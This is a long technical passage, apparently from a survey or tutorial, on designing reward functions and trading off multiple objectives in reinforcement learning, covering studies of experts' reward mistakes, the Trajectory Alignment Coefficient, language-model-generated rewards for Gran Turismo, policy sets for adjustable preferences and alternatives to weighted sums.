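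The study also reports that 68% of the experts overfitted their reward to their algorithm, but this finding is weaker. The 68% is 15 of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues counted a submitted reward function as overfitted if another of the person's attempts beat it by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. That margin is only 2% of the million training steps, and the repeated comparison shows that an average over ten runs can be off by much more. The 53% figure doesn't have this problem because it is based on calculating the best policy for each reward function.

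Not every weight needs careful tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, varied the weight on distance over three orders of magnitude and found hardly any difference in performance when there was no penalty for effort. Adding an effort penalty with too large a weight made the simulated person fail the task. A designer can look for sensitive weights by changing each one tenfold and retraining.

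### Judging single steps

The experts' most common mistake was to judge how good each situation was in itself. Booth and colleagues heard this reasoning from 83% of participants, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant decided that having no thirst was better than having no hunger and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], a reward function whose best policy is to stay at the water forever.

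A rough calculation shows why. In that participant's version of the grid, the food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent standing at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 whenever it becomes thirsty, which averages about 0.18 per step. If it goes for food and doesn't become thirsty on the way, it earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and roughly −1 on each of the nine thirsty steps back. That makes 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about 60% of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and does worse than this.

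Drinking matters here only because it allows the agent to eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more general example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes it best for the agent to stay at that goal. A designer can still reward an intermediate goal if the reward is small enough. The best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 for a version of Hungry-Thirsty was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. Under this function, a hungry agent gains only 0.04 per step from not being thirsty, but at least 0.5 from eating.

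### Comparing whole runs

Asking people to compare whole runs avoids this mistake, because the consequences of each step are already part of what they see. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how well a reward function agrees with such comparisons:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties.

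In the driving example, suppose a person ranks the safe trip (return 10) first, then staying parked (0), then the gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a crash, then a certain crash. These four options form six pairs.

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
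| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a crash return of −50, the only disagreement is that the reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked. A crash return of −100 gets a perfect score of 1, but the reward function still ranks setting off above staying parked whenever the crash risk is below 1 in 11. A designer who would accept only one crash in a thousand trips would need to include a gamble with a risk close to that. Without a gamble in the list, all three reward functions would score 1.

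TAC depends only on the ranking, so potential-based shaping that preserves the ranking doesn't change TAC. A designer can therefore use such shaping to add safe guidance without lowering the reward's TAC.

Ranking runs takes people's time, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many runs are needed. In Hungry-Thirsty, TAC scores based on 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and 25 runs raised this to 0.93. The researchers took runs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high returns. If all the runs were alike, faults in the reward function that appear in other situations could leave the score unchanged.

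They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and made four choices under each of three conditions. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better at the task.

| Information about the reward functions | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
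|---|---|---|
| The four numbers only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The numbers and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| The numbers, TAC and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Muslimani and colleagues describe this as a 41% increase in the success rate and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload. Participants also took about half as long with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times don't include producing a ranking.

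The test favoured TAC in two ways. The "expert" ranking came from counting steps without hunger, so it had none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a real person's ranking. The pairs also mostly tested one kind of error. In 11 of the 12, the worse reward function gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and none of the better ones did. A participant who knew to avoid that could have chosen correctly almost every time without TAC. Still, without TAC, 55% of these practitioners did no better than chance.

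### Tuning eight weights by hand

In a harder test in 2026, Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked eleven practitioners to choose all eight weights for Lunar Lander to match a domain expert's preferences. The expert, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the return of each run, and six also saw TAC.

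Agents trained with the TAC group's weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. The TAC group also reported a workload about 30% lower. Success rates varied widely between participants.

| TAC of the final weights | Participant saw TAC | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
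| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

The four lowest TAC scores all coincided with complete failure, but above 0.61 the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In this small sample, a low TAC predicted failure more reliably than a high TAC predicted success. TAC does not measure whether an agent can learn from the reward. For example, the participant whose reward scored 0.73 gave a safe landing a weight of 1,000 and everything else a weight of zero. This reward ranked the runs fairly well, but it gave the agent almost nothing to learn from until the agent happened to land safely.

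TAC also doesn't identify which weight is wrong. Two participants, including one who saw TAC, gave a positive weight to the change in distance from the pad, which rewarded the lander for moving away. Their scores of 0.41 and 0.42 were low enough to suggest a problem, but didn't show that this weight was wrong. The TAC group still changed its weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the other group.

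### Learning the weights from comparisons

A computer can search for weights with a high TAC instead. The usual difficulty is that TAC changes only when a pair switches order, so most small changes to the weights have no effect on it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues therefore created a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which gives the training loss

L = 1 − average of y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first run and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and α controls how sharply it does so. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the preferred run has a much higher return, and never more than 2 when it has the lower return.

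The standard method uses cross-entropy, a loss that keeps growing as the reward function contradicts a pair's label by a wider margin. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore shift the weights strongly away from values that fit the correct ones. With Soft-TAC, a pair has little influence once the reward function contradicts its label by a wide margin. Label errors provably don't change the best solution if fewer than half the labels for any pair are wrong and some reward function fits all the correct labels. But the proof applies as α grows without limit, when the loss becomes a step function with no useful gradient for training. The experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't cover them.

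The clearest results came from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers collected comparisons that favoured fast, aggressive or timid driving, learned one or two weights for each style, and left the rest of the reward fixed.

| Driving style | Weight learned | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress along the track | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
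| Timid | Penalty for collisions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With the Soft-TAC weight for fast driving, the average lap took 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they didn't finish in better positions.

The fast-driving result is also harder to explain by label noise, because the labels came from recorded lap times and were presumably correct. The pairs that made cross-entropy do worse were probably ones that no single progress weight could fit while the other weights stayed fixed. Ignoring them helped here, but in another task they could be the most important cases.

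Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was smaller in other tasks. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed successfully in 70% of attempts, against 50% with cross-entropy and 100% with the standard hand-written reward. The difference between the two learned rewards was within the noise. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned rewards led to scores of 1,011 and 991, against 2,540 for the standard reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses TAC to compare learned rewards with the original ones, and reports TAC scores between 0.60 and 0.72 for its own method on three simulated tasks. Learning weights from comparisons saves labour, but the learned reward is often a poor substitute for a good existing one.

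### Letting a language model propose the reward

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, automated most of the trial and error. They gave GPT-4o a one-sentence goal, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model wrote the reward components as computer code and chose their weights. Each round then had four steps:

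- GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions.
- A filter kept the five with the highest TAC on the comparisons collected so far.
- The researchers trained an agent on each of the five, and GPT-4.1 compared every pair of agents using race data and video.
- A person watched the winning agent and wrote comments, which went back to GPT-4o for the next round.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times, with four rounds each, and compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined by hand. All ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, which the researchers set from the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Three of the ten had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. When GPT-4o wrote only one reward function per round, eight agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. When a language model replaced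 the human comments, only three stayed within the limits. Human feedback thus seems to have mattered most for good conduct, the hardest part of the goal to measure.

GPT-4.1 was a reasonable judge, agreeing with human judges on 74% of pairs, while the humans agreed with one another on 79%. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video. Newer models are considerably stronger, so these figures may understate what such a system could do now.

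TAC was much less useful. Ma and colleagues checked how often the reward function with the higher TAC also produced the agent that GPT-4.1 preferred after training. TAC predicted this clearly better than chance only when it was calculated from about 100 comparisons. Each round added ten comparisons, so the filter had none in the first round and at most 30 in the last. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

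This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that 12 runs are enough, because the two studies measured different things. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 ranked runs gave 66 correctly labeled pairs, and the test was whether a small sample gave a similar score to a large one. In Gran Turismo, the labels were noisy, and the test was whether the score predicted the result of training. The second test is harder and closer to what a designer needs to know.

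The racing study also suggests that the weights were a bigger problem than the components. Ma and colleagues found that they could make almost any generated reward function agree nearly perfectly with their best one just by changing the weights. They retuned two poor reward functions this way and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but had more collisions, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one. Collisions may be too rare to affect the correlation much, in which case a designer should check separately whether the reward functions agree on them.

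### When two rewards disagree

All these methods produce one set of weights, but when two sources of information conflict, a designer may have good reason not to settle on one set yet. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in to cake. A robot that averages the two rewards ignores the fact that at least one of them is probably wrong.

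Multitask inverse reward design treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true reward. It builds on inverse reward design, which assumes that a written reward leads to good behaviour in the situations its designer tested but perhaps not in others. Booth and colleagues' results fit that assumption, since many experts' rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

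The method picks a random share, such as 30%, and simulates runs in which that share follows the policy for one reward and the rest follow the policy for the other. It then infers a reward function that leads to that mixture of behaviour. Repeating this with different shares produces a set of possible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of them gives a true return at least as high as following the worse of the two original rewards. A plain sum has no such guarantee, as the case of the vanishing shared feature shows.

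Keeping the collection of rewards lets an agent avoid actions that would rule out something people might want. In a simulated kitchen, cake and toast both start with dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot can make dough and then wait for more information. Keeping the collection also makes the robot's choice depend less on the rewards' arbitrary units. When toast was worth 1 and cake between 0.01 and 0.7, adding the rewards always led to toast. With the new method, the robot usually made dough but sometimes did nothing.

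How many options to keep open depends on how far the designer trusts the sources. Suppose both rewards also give pasta a small value. Neither reward leads the robot to make pasta, so the basic method makes dough and gives up that option. A variant called MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take each dish's value from either source. One of these gives cake and toast no value and pasta a little, so the robot keeps the flour. This is safer if both sources may be wrong, but the robot does less without asking.

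The basic method has a more serious limitation when the right answer is a compromise. In another example, Alice's assistant can book a flight that costs $1 and takes 9 hours, one for $2 and 5 hours, one for $6 and 2 hours, or one for $9 and 1 hour. Alice asks for the fastest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The method considers only mixtures of the two extremes, the $1 flight and the $9 flight. A weighted sum of cost and time can rate those two equally and above the $2 flight only if both weights are positive, which would mean that Alice prefers higher prices and longer flights. Negative weights, which penalize cost and time, can select either middle flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method doesn't cover such intermediate trade-offs and say that MIRD-IF does.

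*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also considers many rewards, training a policy against a set of plausible ones that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The designer doesn't have to commit to exact weights but must assume how strong that correlation is.

### Whose rankings, and of which runs?

Rankings can replace guesses about weights, but they require choices that no formula can make, such as which runs to rank. TAC counts every pair equally, so including more pairs of one kind implicitly gives that kind more weight. Suppose 90 pairs of car journeys differ in comfort and 10 differ in safety. A reward function that gets every comfort pair right and every safety pair wrong scores (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. With 50 pairs of each kind, it would score 0.

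Another choice is whose preferences to use. In the Lunar Lander study, the expert was one of the researchers, and in the racing study that used GPT-4o, one of the researchers wrote all the comments. This is reasonable for testing a method, but not for a real car, which affects many people. The aggressive and timid weights in Gran Turismo came from the same components and the same kinds of runs. They differed because the labels favoured different behaviour, so which set is more correct depends on how somebody decides the car should drive.

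Pooling people's answers doesn't settle whose preferences the weights should reflect when people disagree. Suppose a passenger and a pedestrian each judge the same 100 pairs and disagree on 30. Any reward function without ties must contradict at least 30 of the 200 judgements, so its TAC can't exceed (170 − 30)/200 = 0.7. A reward function that matches all the passenger's judgements scores 0.7, and so does one that matches all the pedestrian's. If the sample contained two passengers for every pedestrian, the passengers' reward function would score higher because there were more passengers.

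Soft-TAC could make this worse, because it treats a mistaken label and a sincere minority view the same way. If most people prefer a faster car and a few object to how closely it passes cyclists, training may ignore the objections as it does errors. Muslimani, Du and colleagues leave reconciling several experts to future work. For now, a designer can calculate TAC separately for each group of people and each kind of run, to see who disagrees and about what, which a high average could hide.

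## Should the trade-off be fixed before training or chosen afterwards?

When people disagree about the weights, a developer can train several policies and let each person choose one. This also helps when nobody can predict what a set of weights will produce. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, but finds that a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 does not behave as intended. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that the usual training method commits a model to a single average preference, which the developer chooses.

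### Checking whether there is a trade-off

Offering a choice of trade-off after training is worthwhile only if the metrics conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried to predict this before training. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other metrics. For each pair, they measured how often the two metrics gave the higher score to different answers in the training data, and how strongly their scores correlated on the starting model's answers. They then trained a model at each of several weights.

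Where people had scored the data, the predictions were right in the clearest cases. Every weighting improved both helpfulness and correctness, which disagreed on only 3% of answer pairs, but none improved both helpfulness and concision, which disagreed on 77%. Where GPT-4 had scored the data, helpfulness correlated strongly with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following (0.81 to 0.88), yet no weighting improved both metrics in any of these pairs. The trained models had started to write very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from the repetition. A developer who looked only at the original scores might have asked users to make an unnecessary choice between helpfulness and honesty.

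### Building a set of policies

If the metrics do conflict, the developer needs a coverage set, which *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) defines as a set containing a best policy for every possible weighting. Linear support builds this set step by step. The earlier assistant, for example, is scored from 0 to 10 on completeness and brevity, with weight w on completeness and 1 − w on brevity. Training at w = 1 produces essays that score (10, 0), and training at w = 0 produces single words that score (0, 10). The two policies tie at w = 0.5, so the developer trains there next.

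Suppose that run produces paragraphs scoring (7, 7). Paragraphs tie with essays at w = 0.7 and with single words at w = 0.3, so those are the next weights to try. At 0.7, training might find longer paragraphs scoring (9, 4), for a weighted total of 7.5, compared with 7 for the paragraphs and essays already in the set. The process ends when training at every tie finds nothing better.

Only the ties need checking. Between two neighbouring ties, one policy is the best in the set, and its total changes along a straight line as w changes. The highest achievable total is a convex function of w, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The gap between these totals is therefore largest at one of the ties, and if there is no gap at either tie, there is none between them. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty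 Vehicles* (2026) uses this method for trucks, training next at the weights with the most room for improvement. The finished set still omits balanced policies that are not optimal under any weighting.

### One policy with adjustable weights

A developer can also train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which draws new weights at random for each training episode and rewards the policy according to them. After training, a user can change the weights without retraining the policy.

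De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that a policy given the user's weights can do well on standard tests while ignoring them. One common test takes all the policies the system produced, finds the highest weighted total among them for each weighting, and averages the results. Suppose a faulty assistant writes single words when the user favours completeness and essays when the user favours brevity. The test gives it 7.5, the same as an assistant that follows the user's preference, because both produce essays and single words. The faulty assistant's users get an average of only 2.5. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose using a rank correlation to measure whether each score rises with its own weight, which would expose the fault.

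*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models given the weights in their prompt followed them better when trained on a narrower range of weights.

### Why even weights give uneven policies

Training at evenly spaced weights often fails to produce a varied set of policies, because many of them end up close together. Suppose an assistant can give either a complete answer, scoring (1, 0), or a brief one, scoring (0, 1). It initially gives each half the time, and training penalises departures from this with a strength of 0.1. If the first score has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the best policy gives the complete answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(2w − 1)/0.1)).

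| Policy | Even weights | Complete answers | Corrected weights | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Almost 0% | 0 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.445 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 99.3% | 0.555 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | Almost 100% | 1 | Almost 100% |

Five evenly spaced weights produce only three noticeably different policies. Nearly all the change happens near w = 0.5, where a small shift in the weight is enough to reverse which answer scores higher.

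*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by measuring distance along the Pareto front. If v(w) is how fast the scores move as the weight changes, the distance covered as the weight rises from 0 to w is s(w) = ∫₀ʷ v(p) dp, and the fraction of the front covered is Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1). To space policies evenly along the front, the designer picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The corrected weights in the table follow this rule.

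Φ is usually unknown in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy briefly at each, and adds up the distances between the scores of neighbouring policies. It uses this estimate to choose new weights, then continues training the same policies. The table shows the largest gap between neighbouring policies divided by the smallest, so 1 means even spacing.

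| Task | Policies | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine treasure hunt | 16 | 17.2 | 1.45 |
| Fishing and collecting wood | 11 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car | 6 | 75.0 | 3.75 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 6 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The last two rows are less certain because their results varied widely between repeats or batches. The summarisation test used a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

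Whether policies are evenly spaced depends on the units of the metrics, just as the influence of a weight does. If the designer scored brevity out of 100 and completeness out of 10, SURF would space the policies almost entirely by brevity. With SURF, though, the units affect only which policies are available to choose from.

### How few policies are enough

Kim and colleagues aim for a small loss at every weighting instead of even spacing. Let J_w(π) be policy π's average weighted score, minus any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and let opt_w be the highest value that training can reach. Their algorithm, PALM, returns a set that contains, for every weighting w, at least one policy with

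J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) opt_w − δ.

The designer controls ε and δ through two tolerances, μ and α. With d metrics, the set provably has at most d(2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))ᵈ⁻¹ policies. This bound is far too loose to plan with. For μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which allow ε to be as large as 0.2, it is about 557 policies for two metrics and 86 million for four.

The experiments needed far fewer. PALM lays out a grid of weights but trains at a grid point only if the existing policies might not be good enough there. It checks this using the same convexity as linear support, which means that the best total halfway between two weightings cannot exceed the average of their best totals. It then removes redundant policies. These are the largest sets that Kim and colleagues report for each task.

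| Task | Metrics | Grid points | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer answers | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

At these sizes, PALM's worst loss over the test weights was smaller than that of equally large sets built from even or random weights. This comparison gives PALM an advantage, because PALM obtained more policies than it kept. However, when Kim and colleagues applied the same search and pruning to even weights, with a similar amount of training, the results were still generally worse than PALM's.

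For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as one with all its weight on a single metric. The weights selected by PALM, about 0.70 and 0.30, produced a distinct third answer.

The guarantee covers only weighted totals. At equal weights, essays scoring (10, 0) and single words scoring (0, 10) have the same total, so a set needs only one of them to satisfy the guarantee at those weights. A user who weights the metrics equally might still strongly prefer the one left out.

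### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Another approach trains a separate policy for each metric and combines the policies when the model generates an answer. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called PRISM. For each reward R_k, PRISM trains a positive policy that favours answers scoring well on R_k alone, and it trains a single negative policy that favours answers failing on any of the rewards. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the model follows.

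At each token, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. PRISM combines the logits of its policies:

z = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ − γz₋.

Here z₁ to zₙ come from the positive policies and z₋ from the negative one, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₙ − γ = 1. Suppose the correctness policy scores continuing an explanation 2 points higher than stopping, the brevity policy scores stopping 2 points higher, and the negative policy scores them equally. With weights of 0.7 for correctness, 0.35 for brevity and γ = 0.05, the combined score for continuing is 0.7 higher, which gives it a probability of 67%. Swapping the first two weights reduces that probability to 33%.

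In theory, this produces the same policy as mixing the rewards would. If μ is the current policy, each positive policy is proportional to μ exp(ηR_k), and the negative one to μ exp(ηψ), where ψ is large when any reward is low. Multiplying the positive policies together with powers αₖ and dividing by the negative one with power γ gives

μ exp(η[α₁R₁ + … + αₙRₙ − γψ]),

which is the best policy for a weighted sum with a shared penalty. Any advantage must therefore come from easier training or from being able to change the weights later.

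The derivation also holds only approximately in practice. It applies to complete answers, but PRISM combines probabilities one token at a time, and the factor that makes them add up to 1 depends on the text so far. Each training round also samples answers from the combined policy, so the separate policies depend somewhat on the weights used during training.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO on summed rewards, GRPO on multiplied rewards, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table's overall score for science questions averages correct format, correct answers and the share of answers with both.

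| Model | Best of the three reward-based methods | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Liang and colleagues report an average of 71.3 for PRISM on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the individual scores they list average 65.9, which cuts its lead from 8.0 points to 2.6. PRISM's large gain on DeepSeek came mostly from better formatting. On the harder DeepSeek test, the rate of correct formatting rose to 81%, compared with 28% for the best alternative, while accuracy was 33.0% compared with 30.8%. On tool calling, PRISM was about level with GDPO on one accuracy measure and 1.3 points ahead on the other. It also scored slightly higher on both usefulness and harmlessness in all three tests of those qualities.

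To test whether the trade-off could be controlled after training, Liang and colleagues gave each of three rewards in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each reward's measure was highest when that reward had the largest weight. Giving a reward more weight therefore moves its measure in the intended direction, but three settings are too few to show how finely a user could adjust the trade-off.

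### What a fixed weighting gives up

Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training a model on one weighting of the metrics can make it worse under others. Suppose a model initially gives three answers equally often, with these scores for completeness and brevity: an essay (10, 0), a paragraph (6, 6) and a single word (0, 10). The developer trains it with weights of 0.8 on completeness and 0.2 on brevity. Gans represents training as multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's weighted score and a smaller λ means stronger training.

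| | Average score at 0.8, 0.2 | Average score at 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training (λ = 10) | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Strong training (λ = 1) | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Choosing the best answer once the weights are known | 8 | 8 |

Stronger training helps users who share the developer's weights and hurts users with opposite weights. By Gans's theorem, sufficiently strong training does worse on average than choosing the trade-off afterwards if a different weighting, with a different best answer, might apply after release. The theorem assumes a finite list of possible answers and a single best answer under each of the two weightings. If both weightings have the same best answer, strong training does not necessarily do worse.

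The theorem's most demanding assumption is that someone can find the best answer in the starting model's full list without spending time or money. Real models may produce a good answer only once in thousands of attempts, and Gans accepts that training is preferable when this search is too slow or expensive. He also proves that if the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly, training towards it never makes the average result worse. His argument is therefore strongest for products whose users want different things, and gives little reason to avoid a fixed weighting when everyone agrees on it.

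### Similar scores, different behaviour

Someone who chooses from a finished set usually sees each policy's average scores, which can hide how it behaves. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the submarine task that has treasure on both sides of the map. Two policies can have almost the same scores even though one goes left and the other goes right. If the left side were another country's waters, the person choosing could not tell from the scores which policy would enter them.

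The researchers record 50 runs of each policy and train a neural network to summarise each run's situations and actions as three numbers. The average of a policy's summaries is its position in a "behaviour space". They use two measures to compare each policy's neighbours in that space with its neighbours on the Pareto front. Trustworthiness falls when policies behave alike but have very different scores, and continuity falls when policies with similar scores behave differently. Both equal 1 when the neighbours match. The researchers also plot how far apart each pair of neighbouring policies is in behaviour and in score, and watch videos of the pairs that stand out.

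| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one slope | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated two-legged runner) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Hopper's averages were high, but some policies still differed clearly. Policies 50 and 51, neighbours in a set of 160, had similar scores, but one lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. In HalfCheetah, the differences within the pairs that stood out were barely visible.

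The measurements are approximate. In the submarine task with one slope, neighbouring policies should all have differed equally in behaviour, but the network's estimates of the difference ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. Mone and colleagues also stress that the method can't determine whether a difference matters. Someone still has to watch the runs and decide whether the smooth hopper is better and, if so, whether smoothness should have been a metric.

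### The costs of leaving the choice open

Training several policies takes more computing than training one. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves that one dataset can be enough to find a good policy for every weighting, but it assumes a simulator that can try every action in every situation, which is impossible for open-ended text. Developers of language models can save training runs by merging two trained models, which means averaging their parameters, but the results are mixed. Tsoi and Dönmez found that neither merging nor using the nearest trained model consistently matched training at the desired weight. In the summarisation test by Jiang, Huang and Chen, merging the models trained at the two extreme weights did much worse than training at equal weights. PRISM needs only one training run, but its memory and computing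 grow with the number of rewards plus one, even after release.

Choosing also takes effort, and people may do it badly. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. He shows that a less informative tool with preferences built in can be better when it saves users enough attention, provided they can't simplify the more informative one themselves. Choosing from a menu of three to six policies with example answers, as Kim and colleagues suggest, takes much less effort than setting weights or choosing among 160 policies.

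Safety needs separate treatment, because a system that covers every weighting also covers those that give safety no weight. One of the three policies in the rabbit example did this. Requiring a minimum weight would help, but a large gain in helpfulness could still offset a loss of safety. Gans recommends a separate model that estimates whether each answer is acceptable, with thresholds for showing it, refusing, trying again or passing it to a person. The company running the system would set those thresholds, and users could adjust only the remaining preferences. With a small set of policies, the developer can also test every one before release and remove any that is unsafe, whereas a policy with continuously adjustable weights has too many settings to test them all.

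## What can replace a weighted sum?

A weighted sum always lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. Other scalarizations limit or forbid this trade-off, and each reflects a different judgement about when it is acceptable.

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a carpet. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 1, for four possible answers. Correctness is the share of the necessary advice that the answer gets right.

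| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Politeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Blunt note | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Plain reply | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Cheerful one-liner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With equal weights, the one-liner scores highest even though it gets only a fifth of the advice right. The blunt note scores highest when correctness has between about 1.17 and 2.5 times the weight of each other metric, and the full guide does when correctness has more than 2.5 times the weight. No choice of weights makes the plain reply score highest, because it lies on a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

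The examples below score finished answers. In tasks with many steps, a nonlinear rule usually requires the agent to remember the rewards it has already collected.

### Putting one metric first

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares answers on the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties. With correctness first, the full guide wins. Choosing this order means judging that no gain in brevity can justify even the smallest loss of correctness.

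Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the lower metrics hardly ever count. Training is also difficult. *SPA* (2025), a method that puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in language models, describes exact lexicographic training as infeasible because it would have to finish optimising harmlessness before starting on helpfulness. SPA instead fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers that reflect the priority, which only approximates the strict order. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) puts safety ahead of helpfulness in one of its settings, and advises designers to check that the hierarchy reflects what they intend.

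A threshold makes ties common. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) describes a version that compares min(r₁, t) first and uses r₂ to break ties, so all r₁ scores at or above the threshold t count as equal. With t = 0.7 for correctness, the full guide and the blunt note tie, and the blunt note wins on brevity. With t = 0.85, the full guide wins again.

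### Setting a minimum standard

A constraint also sets a level that is good enough, but usually applies it to an average. The designer maximises the expected value of one reward, R₀, while requiring another, R₁, to average at least b. Lagrangian methods do this by training on

R₀ + λ(R₁ − b),

where the multiplier λ is a penalty weight that adjusts itself. After each update, λ becomes max(0, λ − η(average R₁ − b)), where η is a step size. As *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it. The designer chooses an acceptable level, and training looks for the weight that achieves it.

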